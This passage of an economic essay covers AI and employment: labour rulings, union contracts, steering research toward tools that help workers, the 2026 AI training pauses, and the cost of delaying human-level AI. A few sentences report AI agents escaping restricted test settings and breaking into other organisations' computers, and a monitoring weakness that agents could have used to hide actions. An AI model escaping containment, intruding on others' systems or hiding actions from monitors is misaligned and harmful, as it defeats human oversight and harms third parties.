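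These decisions make it more expensive to replace a worker. The company offered Zhou about a year's pay, so even if it had to pay twice that, two years of saved wages would cover it, not counting the cost of the AI. Chinese courts don't have to follow rulings that other courts publish as "typical examples". The same labour law also allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation, if the employer has first tried changing people's contracts and still needs fewer workers. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, describes workers as still vulnerable because China's leaders are promoting AI while the economy is sluggish.

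Dismissal rules also do little for people who don't yet have a job. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that German factory workers exposed to robots mostly stayed with their employers, often in new roles, while fewer young people found factory jobs. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year can halve its workforce in under seven years by not replacing those who leave.

Strict dismissal rules might even encourage automation. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in 2007 that firms seemed to use more capital per worker after American state courts made it easier for workers to sue over being fired.

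### The writers' agreement

Hollywood's writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting agreement, AI is not a writer and its output does not count as literary or source material. A studio therefore can't give a writer an AI draft and pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. It has to tell her if any material it gives her comes from AI, and it can't make her use AI, though she may choose to if the studio agrees.

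The union demanded a full ban on AI-written scripts but did not get it. The clause that protects jobs most directly, which doesn't refer to AI, requires most series with a writers' room to employ at least three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes.

The Writers Guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike took up part of that season, and studios were also cutting back after spending heavily on streaming, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the contract's AI terms. But the drop shows that a staffing rule can't help a writer if the studio doesn't order the series.

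Studios also compete with companies that have no such agreement. YouTube, where most videos come from people without Guild contracts, accounted for about an eighth of American television viewing in 2025. It had been growing for years before the strike, so there is no sign that the AI terms drove viewers away from the studios. But if AI became good enough to write popular series cheaply, producers outside the agreement could use it without these limits.

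### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stricter terms. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raises pay by about 62%. The contract bars port employers from introducing fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human interaction. Employers may add some semi-automated cranes, but according to the trade press they must add a union job for each one. The ban expires with the contract in September 2030.

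It is hard to tell yet whether the contract has lost these ports any business. Tariffs disrupted trade in 2025, and importers who sent cargo to the West Coast the year before did so because they were worried about a strike. Geography also protects ports. A ship carrying furniture to New Jersey can't unload it in Rotterdam, though goods for Chicago could go through Montreal.

East Coast port employers may have given up little so far by accepting a ban on automation. The International Transport Forum found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others. On the West Coast, where the union allows automation, a study for the employers found that paid hours had grown faster at two automated terminals than elsewhere. A study for the union calculated that automation had eliminated 572 jobs a year at the same two terminals. If automated ports become much better, East Coast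 employers will have more reason to fight the ban in 2030.

Earlier dockworkers couldn't stop the use of shipping containers, but they shared in the gains. As containers reduced the need for labour in New York in the 1960s, the union won its members a guaranteed yearly income. The port's workforce shrank from over 30,000 in the 1950s to a few thousand, but those who lost work kept much of their pay.

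Few workers could negotiate such terms today, since only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

### Why firms might neglect tools for workers

Steering is an attempt to change which machines companies develop. Korinek, Joseph Stiglitz, Acemoglu, Restrepo and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson all argue that research could focus more on augmenting workers. In 2022 Brynjolfsson imagined an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time. He argued that people would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most progress comes from doing new things.

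Companies might not develop tools that help workers, even if those tools are very useful. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give an example that helps explain why. They imagine one AI product that lets anybody with a screwdriver maintain an aircraft by following instructions, and another that helps trained mechanics solve harder problems.

American aircraft mechanics earn about $38 an hour. If an untrained worker with the first product earns $20 an hour but takes 50% longer, a repair that takes a mechanic one hour costs $30 instead of $38, so the airline buys the product. If the mechanic's higher wage only reflects what it costs to train her, the saving is real. But if part of the wage comes from her bargaining power, the airline may be saving money mostly at her expense while using more labour.

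Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find the same problem in a general model. Firms choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even when it is less efficient, because it weakens their bargaining power. Firms also give too little weight to what people get from their jobs besides money, such as meaning and companionship.

Acemoglu and colleagues think another cause is the culture of AI research, in which AGI is the highest goal. They think AI is often better suited to assisting people than to replacing them. A tool that replaces an expert, such as a doctor, has to be right almost every time, but a tool that assists her can be useful even if it is imperfect, because she can notice its mistakes.

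Making workers more productive doesn't always raise their wages. Suppose machines and workers each receive half of all income, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and the number of machines stays fixed. An invention that doubles what each worker can do raises output by a third but lowers wages by 11%, because labour becomes more plentiful relative to machines. Doubling what each machine can do instead raises output by the same amount and wages by 78%.

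Korinek and Stiglitz find that when machines and workers cannot easily replace each other, a government trying to raise wages should favour improving machines over making workers more productive. But if people build enough additional machines over time, making workers more productive does raise wages. Acemoglu and colleagues consider technology clearly good for workers only when it creates new tasks that require human expertise, as computer networks did for electricians.

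### Grants, purchasing and standards

In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests judging publicly funded research partly by its likely effect on workers. But US federal civilian agencies spend only around $3 billion a year on AI research. That is less than half a percent of what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026, so grants alone can't do much to redirect the industry.

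Governments have more influence as customers. They pay for nearly half of American health care and most schooling, and Acemoglu and colleagues recommend starting with these two fields. A school district could buy software that shows a teacher which pupils are stuck, and refuse software designed for classrooms without teachers. Standards could require medical AI to show its evidence so that nurses can question its recommendations.

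Steering can conflict with the rules that protect licensed professions. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing, which could let a nurse with good AI do some of a doctor's work. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *wtf is pro worker ai* that doctors are unlikely to see this as good for workers. He also argues that tools that let less skilled people do expert work can lower experts' pay, but so can universal schooling, which nobody considers bad for workers.

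### Is clean energy a fair precedent?

Solar power shows that governments can change the direction of technology. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, China built huge factories to supply the panels, and panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Solar power eventually became cheap enough to compete without subsidies in many places. A temporary policy can therefore have a lasting effect if it supports a technology while it is still expensive.

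Gans objects that economists could identify pollution as a cost of fossil fuels that the market left out, but the case for steering AI doesn't identify such a cost as clearly. He thinks many of the proposed policies are things their supporters wanted anyway. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) also questions whether governments can predict how a technology will affect jobs.

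The first objection seems too strong. Possible answers include the mechanic's lost bargaining power, displaced workers' inability to borrow, and firms causing one another to lose customers. But nobody has measured these harms well enough to say how large a subsidy should be, and their size depends on how quickly people find new work.

The comparison's bigger weakness is that a better AI assistant may also be a better replacement, whereas a solar panel can't burn coal, however good it gets. Korinek and Stiglitz's own example is satellite navigation, which lets people who don't know a city work as drivers, but self-driving cars use digital maps too. Cheap clean energy also hasn't ended the use of fossil fuels, whose carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2024.

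### How long could steering work?

Zhou's job, checking what AI models wrote, was a new task that AI had created. He started in November 2022, and by August 2025 AI had taken over the work and his employer was suing him. One case doesn't show how long new tasks usually last, but it shows that even the kind of technology Acemoglu and colleagues favour most may help a worker only briefly.

Their argument about reliability also depends on how good AI is. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake 82% of the time, so having a person check the work is valuable. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and many employers would stop paying for the check. Barnett and colleagues think autonomous agents will outcompete tools, but they accept that AI will assist people while its abilities are limited. Much of their disagreement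 with Acemoglu and colleagues is therefore about how long that period will last.

Trammell and Korinek's argument about rising wages implies that successful steering can bring automation forward, unless it also slows the fall in robot costs by drawing research away from robots. In the earlier example, wage growth of 2% a year made a $500,000 robot worth building after about 11 years. If steering raised wage growth to 3%, the robot would be worth building in less than eight years.

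Korinek does not expect steering to work for ever. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), which contains a newer version of his model, finds that steering is most useful when the safety net works poorly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise at first but fall beyond some threshold, where redistribution becomes the better policy. In his essay, Korinek describes steering as a way to gain time to build institutions for sharing income that doesn't come from work.

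### Where such measures can last

American railways employed firemen to tend the fires on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives had no fire, but a 1937 agreement kept firemen on many of them. The railways were losing freight to lorries, and their managers fought the rule until 1963, when a board of arbitrators allowed them to cut about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains. New Jersey's petrol stations have kept their attendants for almost three times as long. They sell to local drivers, their competitors in the state must also have attendants, and each customer pays only a little extra.

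By those standards, a minimum number of nurses per ward has a good chance of lasting, because patients need care nearby and inspectors can count the nurses. Public employers can also keep people on longer than private ones, since cheaper rivals can't easily drive them out of business. About a third of American public employees belong to a union, which helps them defend such rules. Korinek expects machines to replace consultants and car workers sooner than government workers. But public employers depend on taxpayers, who may object if a private school with AI tutors costs half as much and teaches just as well.

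The dockworkers' jobs are hard to move abroad, but their employers can reopen the question of automation every few years. Screenwriters are more exposed because viewers can watch series made anywhere. A rule reserving translation for people would be the hardest to maintain, since a customer could get a machine translation from abroad within seconds.

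## Can the building of human-level AI be slowed, and what would delay cost?

Slower development of AI would give people more time even in occupations that no local rule can protect, such as translation, because customers cannot buy machine translation from abroad until somebody has built the machine. In 2026, two of the leading AI companies temporarily stopped training models or held back finished ones, despite heavy commercial pressure to continue.

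### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, a public letter used the phrase "pacing the frontier" for the opposite approach, slowing the development of the most capable models. By August, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), developers seemed to be slowing down like racing drivers under a yellow flag, though they had no formal agreement to do so.

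| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Version 6.2 came out by late November |
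| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Axios reported OpenAI's summer pause, and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Mowshowitz mentions the release of Astra's successor in *AI #196*.

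Most of these steps followed incidents in which AI agents got out of the restricted settings where companies were training or testing them, and in some cases broke into other organisations' computers. Dario Amodei said, however, that no incident prompted the November delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (the model reliably doing what its developers intend) before starting.

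### Calls for a common slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of development and seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting progress.

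Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary.

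The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Trump also said he would oppose any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. None of these agreements, as reported, limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

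On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Later on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*.

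These companies accepted some commercial loss for safety. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed a model even though it had no large lead and its February policy didn't commit it to pausing in that position. But the pauses lasted weeks, and both companies kept competing. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article.

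Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

No company paused to protect jobs. Amodei's September essay lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, but the measures he proposes concern safety and security. A pause in training also doesn't stop employers from adopting existing models. Korinek and colleagues estimated that by mid-2026 people used AI in only a tenth of the work it could affect, so adoption could rise a great deal without any new model.

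A pause in training might even speed up the adoption of AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and 73% of it went to training, research, free users and other uses besides serving paying customers. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) suggests that slower development would let the company concentrate on earning money from existing models. It could then put more effort into selling AI to firms that have not yet automated anything.

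### Agreement among rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and that Chinese models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind them. If everyone else continued at full speed, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose both leads.

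A year-long slowdown therefore needs an agreement that covers the main rivals. But competition law generally forbids companies from jointly restricting what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because if Anthropic and its competitors all trained fewer models, each could save billions of dollars while customers waited longer for better ones. That saving makes it easier to persuade companies to slow down together, but it also makes their motives harder to know.

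Amodei would rather have Congress impose the limits. His proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. Such a rule would have little effect while each generation takes many months to build. But if AI could one day build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, compared with about 17 under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

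Amodei also wants an agency to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a limit on computing power but names no thresholds. A limit on computing power is easier to apply because an inspector can check it before training starts, but it weakens over time as developers get more capability from the same number of chips. A capability threshold avoids that problem, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until at least part of its training is done.

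OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. The measure is simple, but later training could make a model better at office work without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

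### Verification and large computing facilities

Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping the agreement. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Evaluators embedded in each company could help, much as supervisors who work inside a bank can see more than its published accounts. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

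Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks companies are withholding some of the access they promised in order to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write rules for risk reports that would stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. A slowdown would require evaluators to see at least what each large group of chips is doing. Companies guard this information closely because it shows what they will sell next year.

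Governments could use chips to enforce limits on companies that don't cooperate. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Governments could record where these chips go and license the buildings that hold large numbers of them. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. It is much harder to see what the chips inside are doing, so inspectors would need access to the buildings or a way to monitor the chips remotely.

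American policy now uses control of chips to stay ahead of China. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety, but also wants to keep export controls and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Those measures could lengthen the American lead and give the United States more time to be cautious. But China has little reason to accept a joint limit that would keep it behind. A lasting agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips, subject to inspection.

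### Defection, secret projects and concentrated power

A company or country that broke an agreement would gain more the longer it went undetected. If inspectors discovered the violation within three months and everyone else then resumed, the violator would have a head start of about three months. If discovery took two years, it might have human-level AI before anyone reacted. Quick detection therefore matters more than severe punishment, since a country that had already won a decisive advantage might have nothing to fear from a fine or a trade sanction.

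A developer that believes it is unusually careful has another argument against stopping alone. One reader of StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if another company does. On those numbers, Anthropic would increase the danger by stopping. But the argument doesn't apply to an agreement that binds every developer, and any developer can believe that it is the careful one.

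Some AI projects might never be discovered. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them, partly in buildings that looked like drug factories. An AI project that needs a gigawatt of power is harder to hide, but hiding one would become easier as algorithms improved and the same training needed fewer chips. Secrecy matters less if the aim of slowing AI is to protect jobs, because a hidden laboratory might build human-level AI for an army but could hardly replace millions of accountants without putting a product on the market.

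Others worry about the people in charge of the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never how to control the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he expects leading companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. OpenAI also wants competition to prevent a concentration of power, though it supports common standards.

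Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up could ignore it until it became a serious rival. That only partly answers Le Pogam's objection, because the rules would become expensive just as the start-up began to threaten the leaders. But an unlimited race could concentrate power even more. If one company's AI became much better at improving itself, its rivals might never catch up, whereas a speed limit would give them time to do so. Courts, open licensing rules and several independent inspectors would reduce the danger of a captured regulator, but would also slow decisions.

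### The price of one year

Suppose a worldwide agreement worked and human-level AI arrived a year later than it otherwise would. If the gains are as large as Russell estimated, the whole stream is worth a year's less interest, and at a discount rate of 5% the delay costs

14 − 14/1.05 = 0.67 quadrillion dollars.

That is about 81,000 dollars for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The discount rate barely affects this cost, because a year's delay gives up roughly one year's gain, which Russell's estimate implies is 700 trillion dollars. At a discount rate of 10%, the total gains would be worth half as much, but a year's delay would still cost 640 trillion dollars.

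To compare this with safety, we can use the value of life from which Jones concluded that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to an American. World GDP of 118 trillion dollars comes to about 14,400 dollars a person, or 17% of the American figure. If people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income, one percentage point of risk is worth about 17,000 dollars to the average person. A year's delay then pays for itself if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by about

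81,000/17,000 = 4.8 percentage points.

This adjustment reflects what people can afford, not what their lives are worth. If everyone's life counted as much as an American's, 0.8 points would be enough. Jones also points out that AI-driven growth would give people a more valuable future to lose, which lowers the threshold further.

Human-level AI may also be worth less than Russell's estimate, or the gain may matter less than its dollar value makes it seem. The table below uses values from the earlier discussion of his estimate.

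| Value of human-level AI | Cost of a year's delay per person | Cut in risk needed, life valued in line with world income | Cut in risk needed, life valued as in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 quadrillion dollars (Russell) | $81,000 | 4.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 3.5 quadrillion (an extra dollar's value falls in proportion to consumption) | $20,000 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1.35 quadrillion (it falls with the square of consumption) | $7,800 | 0.5 points | 0.08 points |
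| 1.2 quadrillion (the world's present wages) | $7,000 | 0.4 points | 0.07 points |

The choice between the first and third rows could decide whether a delay is worthwhile. The median AI researcher estimated the existential risk at 5% or 10%. If that is right, a one-year delay would have to remove roughly all of a 5% risk, or half of a 10% risk, to justify postponing Russell's full prize. If people who are already rich gain little from more income, the delay would need to remove only about a tenth of a 5% risk, or a twentieth of a 10% risk.

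Amodei believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but doesn't say by how much. A two-year delay would lose about 9.4 percentage points in the first row and 0.9 in the third. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because models were then too weak to display the behaviour researchers needed to study. By the same reasoning, how much safety a year's delay would add depends on when it happens and how researchers use it.

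Chips would keep improving during a pause unless governments limited them too. If computing power doubled every ten months, developers returning after two years could use about five times as much. They might recover part of the lost time quickly, in which case society would lose less than two years' gains. But faster progress after the pause would also leave less time to study each new generation of AI systems before the next.

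### Money instead of time

Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI development continues. He starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as great as that from COVID-19.

His simplest calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is how much spending reduces risk, and he assumes that spending 1% more lowers it by at least 0.01%. The second is the risk itself, set at 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. This gives

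0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or about 1.8% of GDP a year. In the full model, AI's danger arrives once, after ten years, and money can remove up to half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, and it averages more than 8% across many combinations of assumptions. It falls to zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending hardly reduces it.

Spending one percent of world GDP on safety would cost about 144 dollars a person each year, far less than the 81,000 dollars a year's delay would cost on Russell's figures. If that money could buy the same safety, spending it would be much better than delay. But some research can't be hurried by hiring more people, and new researchers would have little time to study each model if developers replaced it every few months. Anthropic is trying to do both by delaying its model and moving more than 100 employees to safety and related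 work.

Economic models differ on whether slower growth is safer. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which adopting a transformative technology later is better if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might be safer, because a richer society would spend more on protection and pass through the dangerous period sooner.

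### Who gains from waiting?

People who would lose their jobs could reasonably want a delay even if it didn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose human-level AI would immediately end all paid work. Delaying it by a year would give the world's workers another year's wages, 60 trillion dollars, but the world would give up a gain of about 670 trillion. Workers as a group would be better off with the delay if they would otherwise receive less than about 9% of that gain through lower prices, investments or government payments. If they could count on a larger share, compensating them would be cheaper than delaying the technology.

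A delay could also lead to more deaths by postponing cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people, 0.76% of the world's population, die each year. If human-level AI eventually prevented half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 31 million more deaths. Leaving out future generations, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points to save as many people in expectation.

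These deaths add little to the 4.8 points needed on Russell's estimate, but they raise the 0.5 points in the third row to more than 0.8. Extra income means less and less to people who are already rich, but they still want to live longer.

Counting lives treats a death at 85 like a death at 30. Many of the people whom cures would save are old and might live another ten years if cured, while an average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. Measured in years of life, the threshold might therefore be about a quarter as high. If AI also made it possible to slow ageing, the threshold could be much higher.

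The loss would also be smaller if a slowdown applied only to new frontier models. Researchers could keep using existing AI, including specialised systems such as Alphabet's CellGemma, which predicts how human cells will respond to possible treatments. But for someone seriously ill today, even a small delay may matter more than a reduction in risks that mostly threaten younger people.
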